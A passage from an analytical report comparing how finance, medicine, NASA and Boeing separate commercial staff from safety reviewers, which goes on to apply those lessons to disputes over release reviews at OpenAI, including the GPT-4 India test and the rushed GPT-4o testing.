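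Under the same guidance, the chief risk officer (CRO) should report directly to the board or its risk committee, which should approve the CRO's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. If a bank removes its CRO, it should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. With the same protections, a safety lead at an AI company would not depend on the product chief for a bonus, and the company could not dismiss the lead quietly.

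The Basel Committee wants risk officers to take part in decisions about new products rather than be isolated from the business, and it wants their staff to understand markets and products. Some banks rotate employees between business and risk roles, which can help each side understand the other. The committee accepts this if risk managers do not oversee activities they used to run. By the same rule, a product manager could join an AI company's safety staff but could not review the product they had just been building.

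Some chief risk officers (CROs) sit on the committee that approves loans, where they learn about risks the bank is about to take. But a CRO who has approved a loan may find it awkward to criticise it later. The Basel Committee reports that some banks therefore give the CRO a veto but no power to approve. A safety lead who votes for a launch and then finds a fault in the model would be in the same position.

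Berg's findings fit the Basel principle, since the risk managers who reduced defaults earned nothing from loan volume. Ellul and Yerramilli's findings support giving risk officers high standing. Neither study compared chief risk officers with and without revenue targets, so the evidence for that part of the principle is indirect.

### Comparing the effects

A tie to the sponsor makes a drug adviser about 10 percentage points more likely to vote for approval, while a risk manager's review cuts mortgage defaults by more than half. These figures are hard to compare because the first measures a change in opinions and the second a change in results. Comparing how many decisions changed is more informative. Removing the members with ties would not have changed the outcome of any of the 43 drug votes that Lurie and colleagues recounted, while the bank's risk managers refused about a fifth of the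 applications they received.

This suggests that giving the final decision to an independent person can matter more than removing a few members with ties. But part of the difference comes from the cases themselves, since many of the drug votes were unanimous and the bank sent its risk managers the more doubtful loans. The COX-2 vote shows that members with ties can matter a great deal when a committee is closely divided.

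An outside expert with financial ties depends on the sponsor far less than an employee whose job is to sell. The expert's main job is usually at a hospital or university, and only 19% of the advisers' consulting arrangements with a known value were worth more than $10,000. The sponsor cannot dismiss the expert or set the other members' pay. A head of product depends on one company for salary, bonus and reputation, and may outrank the reviewers. In Pham-Kanter's terms, every employee has an exclusive tie to the sponsor. The average effect among drug advisers therefore probably understates how strongly a commercial leader would favour a release, even if part of that effect arises because companies choose sympathetic experts.

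The bank's loan officers more closely resemble a head of product. They earned more when the bank lent more, and they knew things about the customers that the reviewers did not. The bank kept them in the process and kept paying them for volume, but took away their final decision on the riskier loans. It had thousands of loans to help it learn where to set the risk cut-off, and could see within two years which borrowers had defaulted. An AI company makes far fewer major releases, and a reckless release may cause no disaster, so the company would have much less evidence about which releases its product team could safely approve alone.

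## Rules that keep sales staff out of review in finance and medicine

The bank in Berg's study chose to take the final decision on risky mortgages away from its loan officers. In parts of finance and medicine, regulators or an industry code require firms to keep sales staff out of certain judgements. Most of these rules followed scandals, and the ways firms have since broken them show which kinds of separation are hard to evade.

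### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors rely on ratings, but the company selling the bonds usually pays for them and can take its business to a more generous agency. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the agencies. Its staff examined how the three largest had rated bonds linked to subprime mortgages and found signs that employees who brought in business had raised commercial concerns with the people writing the rating criteria. In 2010 Congress ordered the SEC to stop sales and marketing considerations from influencing ratings.

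The SEC responded in 2014 with Rule 17g-5(c)(8). The rule bars an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating if anyone who helped determine the rating, or helped develop the method behind it, also takes part in sales or marketing or is influenced by sales or marketing considerations.

The SEC first proposed only the ban on doing both jobs. Critics replied that managers could still base analysts' appraisals on market share, or let investment bankers help choose the analysts who would rate their deals. The SEC then added the part about influence, listing pay, appraisals, pressure from clients and pressure from managers outside sales as possible channels. The final rule covers control over reviewers' jobs and pay as well as seats on the rating committee.

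Credit rating agencies may handle some conflicts of interest through disclosure and internal procedures. S&P, one of the three largest agencies, wanted the same treatment for the conflict between sales and ratings, but the SEC prohibited that conflict outright. A sales manager who presses analysts for a better rating can put the agency in breach even if the analysts ignore the pressure. If the breach affected a rating, the SEC can suspend the agency's registration for up to a year or revoke it, without showing that the breach was wilful.

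The rule still lets analysts discuss credit analysis with clients and speak at conferences, provided they don't promote the agency's services. If a client wants a single meeting about both analysis and fees, the agency can bring both teams, but the salespeople must leave while analysis is discussed, and the analysts must leave while fees are discussed.

Small agencies can apply for an exemption if they have too few staff to separate the two functions. One commenter objected that an agency that small should not qualify for registration. Others thought the whole rule went too far. SEC commissioner Michael Piwowar called the ban on sales and marketing too broad, according to Treasury & Risk's *Credit Raters Face New SEC Rules* (2014).

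### Morningstar's analysts

The SEC brought its first case under the rule in May 2020, almost five years after the rule took effect, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Morningstar Credit Ratings was trying to expand into rating unusual bonds, such as those backed by aircraft leases. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Morningstar Credit Ratings, LLC* (2020), the director of business development told analysts to identify potential clients, arrange marketing meetings and keep following up. A spreadsheet listed analysts as the lead contact for more than 45 prospects.

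One Morningstar analyst had been pursuing a bond issuer that stopped answering. He wrote a commentary saying that Morningstar would rate the issuer's bonds higher than other agencies had. He sent it to the issuer the day it was published and asked for another meeting. Morningstar eventually won work from the issuer.

Morningstar had a written firewall policy, but it only stopped analysts from discussing fees or negotiating terms. They could take part in everything else in a sales campaign. Senior managers received regular reports on the analysts' efforts, and analysts mentioned their success with clients in their self-evaluations.

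Morningstar settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $3.5 million, withdrew the affected ratings and agreed to train its staff. The SEC had to show only that the same people were rating bonds and selling ratings, not that any rating was too high. The emails and the spreadsheet made this fairly easy to show.

### Pressure through approved channels at S&P

S&P had separate commercial and analytical staff, and its compliance department monitored what the two groups said to each other about ratings. Compliance officers read many of the emails before they were delivered, removed anything improper and listened to certain calls. The SEC's *In the Matter of S&P Global Ratings* (2022) shows how pressure from commercial staff still reached the analysts.

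In July 2017 an issuer hired S&P to rate bonds backed by unusually large mortgages, the first deal of this kind S&P had won in more than two years. On August 4 the analysts found a mistake in their early calculations. S&P's criteria required a minimum cushion against losses of 0.75% for the top rating, AAA, and the deal provided 0.65%. The issuer had already sold most of the bonds to investors based on the earlier figures, and threatened to drop S&P and end the relationship.

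Over the next five days, the commercial staff sent the analysts many emails and meeting requests and spoke to them on several calls. One email warned of "major ramifications" for S&P's return to this market. A compliance officer deleted that sentence, but a colleague in compliance then sent the analysts the full version. The same thing happened with another email on August 9.

Meanwhile, the analysts told the issuer that the deal qualified, then that it did not, and the issuer threatened to sue. The analysts worked late the night before the rating committee met and concluded that a special feature of the deal could supply the missing 0.10 percentage points if there was at least a modest downturn within 15 years. S&P's official economic outlook covered only three to five years, so they researched past downturns themselves. The committee unanimously approved the AAA rating.

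The rating may still have been defensible. An internal review group disagreed with the analysts' judgement but found that they had not misapplied the criteria. S&P then added new members to the final committee, which heard from both sides and was again unanimous. The SEC nevertheless found a violation, because the content, urgency and number of the commercial staff's messages had made those staff participants in the rating. S&P paid $2.5 million and agreed to withdraw the ratings, also without admitting or denying the findings.

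S&P had reported the case itself. It also replaced its monitoring system with a near-ban on contact. From the start of work on a new rating until its release, commercial staff may discuss the rating only with certain senior analytical managers, and compliance must supervise the conversation. This rule is easier to enforce because it is simpler to tell whether a salesperson has emailed an analyst than to judge whether a sentence in an email amounts to pressure.

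SEC inspectors have continued to find breaches elsewhere. Sidley's *U.S. SEC Office of Credit Ratings Publishes Annual Staff Report* (2024) describes a large agency where the chair of rating committees pressed colleagues to give higher ratings for business reasons. Someone reported the problem through a compliance hotline, and the agency dismissed the chair. At a small agency, managers judged analysts by how many rating actions they completed each week. A senior manager there also stopped the compliance officer from enforcing the policy on who could attend meetings between clients, analysts and marketing staff.

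In the following year's report, SEC staff (2025) wrote that the small agency had dropped its weekly measure. They also found that a senior employee with a sales role at a small agency had talked to an analyst about the need to act on numerous ratings, and that a rating committee then met at short notice. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings but gave the employee a warning letter.

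In these cases, agencies with written policies and separate departments still broke the rule, and some of the pressure came from people outside sales. The cases do not show whether ratings have become more accurate since 2015.

### Stock research

Investment banks employ analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. The same banks earn fees by helping companies sell shares or merge, and a company might not hire a bank whose analyst has told investors to sell its shares. In the late 1990s, some banks published biased research to please the companies that paid them for other services.

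Ten large firms joined the Global Research Analyst Settlement with US regulators in 2003, and two more joined in 2004. Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* explains that the firms had to put barriers between analysts and bankers, pay for independent research and make standard disclosures. They also could not base analysts' pay on investment banking revenue. Industry regulators adopted related rules for all brokerages at about the same time, and Madureira's *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (2004) treats these rules and the settlement together. It is therefore hard to tell how much the settlement achieved on its own.

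*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared recommendations before and after the rule changes. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative. Analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations. This suggests that the rules removed much of the bias towards "buy" but left some of the bias against "sell".

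However, neutral and pessimistic recommendations became more common and less informative, and recommendations overall also became less informative. Part of the reason may be that advice to sell 20 stocks out of 100 tells investors less about each one than advice to sell only the worst 5. Many brokerages also replaced five grades of recommendation with three, so each grade had to cover a wider range of opinions. Banks may also have spent less on research once it could no longer help them win other business, though the before-and-after comparison cannot establish this.

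The benefit to investors also depends on how far the old bias had misled them. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter?*, found that conflicts made analysts more optimistic, especially during the late-1990s bubble, but that share prices and trading volumes reacted as if the market already discounted their advice. Retail investors may have been less careful than the market as a whole, but the reforms may not have helped them much. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* reports on a later study in which recommendations improved for institutional investors but not for retail investors.

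Banks also used analysts in sales without putting them in a room with bankers. In 2010 Toys "R" Us was choosing banks for a planned share sale and asked each bank's analyst to present separately to the retailer's managers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerages, later fined ten firms a total of $43.5 million for using their analysts to solicit the business and offering favourable research. The client had arranged the breach, and the banks went along because each knew that its rivals' analysts would be presenting too.

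### Loosening the settlement

A court removed or changed some of the settlement's restrictions in March 2010, and in 2015 FINRA adopted Rule 2241, which covers conflicts between analysts and bankers across the industry. In 2025, banks still bound by the settlement asked to end its remaining requirements. The SEC agreed on December 5, subject to court approval, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025).

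The requirements at issue included a firewall restricting communication between research and investment banking. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) reports that the banks considered the restrictions no longer necessary. Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, called them outdated and costly and expected the change to make more research available (*Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). FINRA's chief executive also defended the decision, on the grounds that the rules for research had changed since 2003 (Cook, *Time to Move On*).

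Rule 2241 still bars investment bankers from supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and analysts still may not help pitch for banking business. The main change is that the largest banks can rely more on their own policies to manage conversations between bankers and analysts. S&P became stricter after finding in 2017 that supervised conversations were not enough.

### Grants and medical questions at drug companies

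Drug companies give hospitals and medical societies grants for education, and they answer doctors' questions about their products. Both activities can become a form of selling. A grant can reward a hospital for buying a drug, and an answer can promote a use that regulators have not approved. US doctors may prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, but the company may not advertise it for that use.

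Warner-Lambert agreed in 2004 to pay $430 million over its promotion of the epilepsy drug Neurontin for unapproved uses. According to the US government, the company had used "medical liaisons" who presented themselves, often falsely, as scientific experts. The case shows why a job title is poor evidence that someone is separate from sales, since these employees were on the medical side on paper but did sales work.

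In 2003, the inspector general of the US health department advised manufacturers to separate grant-making from sales and marketing, and to award grants by objective criteria that don't depend on how much the recipient buys. The advice is voluntary, but a grant meant to reward purchases can break the federal anti-kickback law. In 2011, the FDA recommended in draft guidance that medical or scientific staff independent of sales and marketing write the answers to questions about unapproved uses.

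Settlements turn some of this advice into obligations. A company accused of fraud may sign a corporate integrity agreement, usually lasting five years, and in return the inspector general agrees not to exclude it from government health programmes. These agreements commonly bar sales and marketing staff from decisions on grants, and an outside organisation checks whether the company complies.

Sales representatives are often the first to hear a doctor's question. They can pass it to the medical department but should not answer it themselves if it concerns an unapproved use. A representative could get round this rule by prompting the doctor to ask, so some agreements require the company to log the questions and look for suspicious patterns, such as one representative passing on an unusual number of questions about the same unapproved use.

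Pay can also undermine the separation between sales and review. When GlaxoSmithKline settled a $3 billion case in 2012, it agreed to stop paying US sales representatives according to sales targets for their territories. This addressed the motive for improper promotion as well as the opportunity, but it also removed an easy way to measure how hard representatives were working.

### Who signs a British drug advertisement

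Marketing staff have a larger role in reviewing advertisements because they usually write them. Under the code of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, a company may not issue promotional material for a prescription medicine until a qualified person has certified its final form. The certifier must be a doctor or pharmacist registered in the UK, or a dentist if the product is only for dental use, and must not be the person who developed the material.

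The marketing team can explain a claim, supply the studies behind it and rewrite the text when the certifier objects, but it cannot approve its own work. US companies commonly use a similar process, in which marketing staff bring a draft to medical, legal and regulatory reviewers. A product manager may attend the whole meeting, but the reviewers decide whether the material can go out.

The code used to require two signatures, and the second could come from a senior company official with no medical qualification. Since 2016 it has required only one, from a qualified signatory. Losing the second reader may let more errors through, but the remaining signatory cannot assume that somebody else has checked the material.

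The certifier is still usually an employee or contractor of the company, so the code separates the decision from marketing without making it fully independent. The code also helps only if the company recognises something as promotion. In 2023 the association suspended Novo Nordisk for two years over weight-management courses it had funded for health professionals. The code's enforcement bodies judged the courses to be disguised promotion of the company's drug Saxenda.

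### What makes separation hold, and what it costs

The more successful rules ban conduct that an outsider can observe. Investigators can use records to show that an analyst pitched to a client or that a marketing manager approved a grant. They find it much harder to prove that commercial considerations influenced someone's judgement, and at S&P they relied on five days of emails and calls to do it. The ban on influence is still useful, because without it an agency could keep its salespeople out of the committee but pay the committee for pleasing clients.

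Outside enforcement matters too. Morningstar's managers knew what their analysts were doing, and the small rating agency's compliance officer could not overcome a senior manager. The SEC could demand both firms' records and did not depend on their managers for its budget. Internal reporting also helped. A hotline exposed the committee chair, and S&P reported itself, but both agencies knew that an inspector would visit every year.

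The rules all allow some communication between the two sides. Analysts can explain their methods to clients, sales representatives can forward questions, and marketing staff can defend an advertisement to its reviewers. The commercial side can supply facts but cannot take part in the judgement. The Basel Committee gives similar advice for banks' risk officers.

The staffing cost is fairly easy to estimate. In 2014 the SEC estimated that an additional credit analyst would cost about $591,000 a year, including overheads, plus $55,600 to hire. Morningstar's penalty would have paid for that analyst for almost six years, so a firm of its size could afford separation. A much smaller agency might have to turn away business or leave the market. But the SEC acknowledged that exempting such agencies could give them an unfair advantage, because they might attract clients with generous ratings.

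The loss of information is harder to measure. The SEC expected that salespeople might explain a rating agency's methods less well without analysts present. Analysts can also miss information they need about a deal if a salesperson has to find a senior manager and a compliance officer before mentioning it. Stock research is the only one of these cases with a good before-and-after measurement, and its recommendations became less biased but also less informative overall. A firm that separates its reviewers from sales should therefore check whether their judgements are still useful, as well as whether anyone has broken the rule.

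## What accident inquiries found at NASA and Boeing

Official reports on two space shuttle disasters and on Boeing's 737 MAX describe in unusual detail how contracts and schedules affected safety judgements. Accident investigators start from a decision that turned out badly and can question the people who made it, whereas the SEC did not have to show in the credit-rating cases that commercial pressure had made any rating wrong.

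### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after lifting off on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. A private company, Morton Thiokol, supplied the boosters to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, used testimony to reconstruct how the two organisations had agreed to launch.

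Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. The coldest the seals had been on any earlier flight was 53°F, and more gas had leaked past them on that flight than on any other. In a teleconference on the evening of January 27, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the seals would be at least 53°F.

Marshall was Thiokol's customer and had a launch planned for the next morning. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, disputed Thiokol's reasons for recommending against the launch. He later accepted that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, but said the remark had been quoted out of context. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation. He also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol could still have stopped the launch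 by standing by its recommendation.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then said they needed a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without the engineers. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

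Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launch. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Afterwards, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, argued again for a delay and was told that the decision was not his concern. Mulloy and his manager then telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the seals. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

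The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". This motive is partly an inference. Mason said Marshall's criticism made little difference to him, and Lund gave a different explanation for changing his mind. Thiokol normally had to prove that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its staff came to believe that they had to prove the boosters would fail, which they could not do.

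Even someone with perfect foresight could not have met that standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the joints held, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. As in the voting example, the outcome can depend on whether release or refusal is the default. Thiokol's managers changed the default partway through a meeting, and Lund said he did not notice until days later.

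NASA had safety staff, but nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had placed safety offices at two of its centres under the organisations they were supposed to check. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director responsible for developing shuttle hardware. At headquarters, the chief engineer oversaw safety with a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another a tenth.

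### Deliberate trade-off or accepted routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a rival account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that managers did not knowingly trade safety for the schedule when they approved the launch. Each time a shuttle returned with damaged seals, engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol found reasons to regard the damage as acceptable, until flying with it was normal and within the rules. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, pressure to keep flying mattered because it had become part of how people worked.

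Much of the commission's own evidence fits this reading. From the tenth mission onwards, more than half of the flights had damage or leaks at the main booster joints. After a severe case in 1985, Marshall imposed a formal constraint on launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The booster project did not classify the damage as an anomaly, so it never appeared in the reports that would have alerted Aldrich. The commission also found that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers seemed to believe the damage was critical.

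The routine acceptance of damage explains the evening before the launch less well. Thiokol's engineers had recognised that the cold was outside their experience, and their company had formally advised against launching. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The two accounts are partly compatible, since years of accepting damage would have made it easier for managers to give a customer the answer it wanted.

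The two explanations point to different remedies, however. If Thiokol gave way to please its customer, managers with an interest in the contract should not have had the last word. If people had stopped seeing the damage as a warning, reviewers with no commercial ties could have approved the launch too. Safety staff at an AI company could similarly get used to a worrying test result if several earlier models had the same result and caused no harm after release.

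### A technical authority with its own money

After Challenger, NASA announced a system of independent checks and a new panel to assess flight safety. Seventeen years later, foam that came loose during launch led to the destruction of the shuttle Columbia, and another seven astronauts died. The investigating board found that NASA still lacked an independent safety programme, according to PBS (2003). Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, quoted the board as finding a "broken safety culture" in which cost and schedule took priority over safety.

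The board proposed an independent technical authority, according to Spaceflight Now. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters. The authority alone would grant waivers from technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, look for trends in the data and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Each of these powers addresses a failure before Challenger, when the booster project's manager waived a constraint on his own hardware and the project decided that damaged seals were not an anomaly.

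NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) cited the precedent of a NASA office of reliability and quality assurance that the human spaceflight programme funded in the early 1960s, and that had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963.

This proposal addresses both explanations of the Challenger accident better than changing the committee's membership would. It takes the final decision on exceptions away from the people with a schedule to meet, and it gives someone outside the project the job of noticing when a warning has become routine. But even with separate funding, the authority's staff could also grow used to a recurring fault.

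NASA's administrator promised to comply fully with the board's recommendations. By March 2004, NASA had formed an Engineering and Safety Center to provide independent testing, analysis and review. That was a smaller change than the board wanted, because the centre could review waivers but not refuse them. NASA later appointed technical authorities outside its programmes' chain of command, an approach that continued after the shuttle was retired. Recent calls for AI companies to adopt nuclear-style safeguards also rely on separating technical judgement from production.

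### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

NASA is a government agency, and the pressure on it came more from its flight schedule than from revenue. Boeing sells aircraft and employs some of the people who decide whether those aircraft meet the safety rules.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* describes how this works at Boeing, which holds an ODA and has a unit of more than 1,000 people who approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. While doing this work, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, and Boeing must protect them from conflicting duties and other interference. But Boeing also employs them, and so controls their salaries and careers.

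In November 2016, during certification work on the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its employees who represented the FAA. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A whistleblower gave the survey results to Congress, and they appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

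More than 520 people responded, and 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80% had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule and the confusion of working for both the company and the regulator. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the investigation, wrote in a letter to colleagues that 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported pressure.

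Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, replied that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report it. Both figures can be true, since an employee may know the procedure and still be afraid to use it. The survey measured perceptions, not whether pressure had led anyone to approve an unsafe design. Still, 39% is about four times the share that Vogeli and colleagues found on ethics boards in 2014, although the two surveys used different questions.

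The committee also found that some representatives had not told the FAA what they knew. In 2016, one raised concerns inside Boeing but did not relay them to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design, according to Business Jet Traveler. A regulator that delegates checks to a company's employees also relies on them to report problems.

Warnings also came from the commercial side of the company. In June 2018, Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted employees were bypassing established processes, and recommended pausing production. Pierson later testified that when he compared this with military practice, the programme head replied that the military is not a profit-making organisation. Boeing did not slow production. The committee found no evidence that the problems Pierson identified contributed to either crash,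 but his case shows that a production manager can argue for a delay.

### Whether the interference ended

Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020. Boeing reorganised so that all its engineers reported up to the chief engineer. In 2021 it separated the administration of the certification unit from design engineering and the business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for the certification unit's members.

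In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made it illegal for supervisors at makers of large airliners to interfere with employees doing certification work. The act required the FAA to approve new members of the company units that do this work, and to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems and a code of ethics that makes safety the highest priority. It also required an expert review of whether companies such as Boeing could be trusted with decisions the FAA delegates to them.

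The review panel reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. It found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not removed opportunities for interference and retaliation, particularly in decisions about salaries and whom to furlough first. Some engineers in the unit had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Supervisors who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's certification work. Some of the unit's members said their managers had behaved differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns about interference.

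The panel calculated that product safety made up only about 4% of Boeing executives' annual incentive award for 2022. This gives executives a strong incentive to concentrate on everything else the award measures, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

The panel also found that the unit's separation made some employees hesitant to discuss compliance with its members and led some people to perceive a heated technical argument as interference. The panel recommended making clear that members could mentor colleagues without compromising their independence.

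FAA staff described cases in which the agency's own managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf, without consulting either group. Protecting those employees from Boeing's managers would not have prevented this.

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and was tracking Boeing's progress on them, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). A limited search found no later official review of whether interference had stopped. Boeing gave the panel no measurements of how well its changes had worked, and the panel did not count cases of interference. Repeating the 2016 survey would be a simple way to check whether pressure had become less common.

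### The routes in each case

| Route of influence | Challenger | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| A seat on the body | Thiokol's senior managers joined the engineers' discussion | Supervisors from outside the unit helped audit its engineers |
| The final decision | Four managers reversed the engineers' recommendation | FAA managers sometimes overruled reviewers after agreements with Boeing |
| Control over jobs and pay | Safety offices reported to the organisations they checked | Boeing controlled salaries, careers and furlough rankings |
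| Control of the launch date | Engineers had an evening to support their case | Employees named the schedule as a source of pressure |

On the night before Challenger's launch, control over the final decision mattered most. Lund was Thiokol's vice president of engineering, so a rule that only engineers could vote would have let him take part. Forbidding Thiokol's managers from reversing a recommendation against launch without the engineers' agreement might have helped more. At Boeing, control over jobs and pay was the most persistent source of influence, and it continued after a change in reporting lines that was meant to end it.

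### What inquiries miss

Governments hold inquiries after disasters, so it is hard to learn from inquiries how often commercial pressure causes harm. Mulloy waived the same launch constraint before six flights that returned safely, and no commission studied those flights. If schedule pressure was present before every shuttle launch, finding it before the one that failed does not show that it caused the failure.

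Investigators also judge decisions knowing the outcome. The Rogers Commission wrote that the trend in seal damage was easy to recognise "in retrospect", and Marshall's quality director said that, properly assembled, the data "jumps off the page". In 1985 the same data was mixed in with reports on thousands of other parts. Several officials testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known of the engineers' objections, but when they testified they already knew that seven people had died.

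Democratic staff, who may have had interests of their own, wrote the House committee's report. Its judgement that Boeing's leaders put production above safety is broader than its evidence about any single decision. The 2024 panel was less exposed to hindsight because Congress had asked it to examine a working system rather than explain a crash. But it relied heavily on interviews, and some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand.

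These reports are therefore better evidence of how pressure influences a decision than of how often it changes one. To estimate how often this happens, an AI company would need to study all the releases that went ahead over its reviewers' objections, including those that caused no harm. OpenAI should be able to do this from the SAG's records, but outsiders cannot.

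## Disputes over safety decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors, executives and researchers have described some of its safety decisions in interviews, in letters and in court. Many of them had fallen out with the company or its chief executive, and some now work for competitors. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a trial in spring 2026 over Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission.

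The table lists the disputes in order and matches each one to the nearest route of influence, on the assumption that OpenAI's critics are right about what happened.

| Dispute | Nearest route of influence | Known part of a commercial leader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Final decision | Microsoft ran the test, but the people responsible are unknown |
| Whether a later GPT model needed review | Final decision | None below the chief executive |
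| GPT-4o testing, 2024 | Launch date | Unnamed executives wanted an early launch |
| Over-flattering update, 2025 | Final decision | OpenAI has not said who decided |
| Adult content, 2026 | Jobs and pay | One product leader announced the feature and another objected |
| Reorganisation, July 2026 | Jobs and pay | None; a research executive took over safety |
| Dismissals, October 2026 | Jobs and pay | None |

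Altman oversees both the safety staff and the commercial functions, so his involvement in a decision is not enough to show a commercial motive.

### Approvals by the joint board with Microsoft

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had approved it. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, based partly on the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed after publication that it had. Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account of his brief removal as chief executive in November 2023.

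Microsoft shared control of the joint board and also wanted to improve its search engine. Its test is the clearest case of a commercial partner going ahead without the reviewers. But no public record shows who at Microsoft allowed the test or why, and a team could have skipped a fairly new procedure by mistake.

The same account describes a second problem that winter. Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. A director who believed Altman would have had no reason to ask about the other two. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified at the trial that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist investor pressure but relied on the leadership to keep the board informed.

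Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, gave the most direct evidence about the DSB. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports on her video deposition, which the court watched on May 6. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department saw no need for a new GPT model to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told the truth, she said no.

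Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. This seems to be the same episode that Murati described, but in her account the review took place. Molo put his version to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but his answer assumed that Molo's facts were right.

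OpenAI responded that Musk mainly wanted to undermine a competitor to his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury rejected the suit in May, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled Murati.

Murati testified under threat of perjury, as Dupré (2026) points out in *Under Threat of Perjury*, but she also runs a rival AI company. She called the criticism of Altman "completely management related" and did not attribute his statement to revenue or a launch. An earlier review of Altman's removal, which the law firm WilmerHale conducted for OpenAI's new board, also weighed against a commercial explanation. The company's March 2024 summary of the review attributed the removal to a loss of trust rather than concern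 about product safety or the pace of development.

Whatever Altman's reasons, the episode shows that a release could escape review without anyone overruling a reviewer, simply because an executive persuaded a colleague that the rules did not apply. Murati prevented that by asking the lawyer directly, which a less senior employee might not have felt able to do.

### Testing GPT-4o before its launch

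OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet the company's launch date. They had about a week to do the tests. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testers knew whether the model was safe.

The Wall Street Journal published a similar account in September 2024. It reported that there were nine days for testing and that executives wanted to launch before Google's event. This is one of the few disputes at OpenAI for which reporters have described a specific commercial motive, although they relied on anonymous sources and did not identify the executives.

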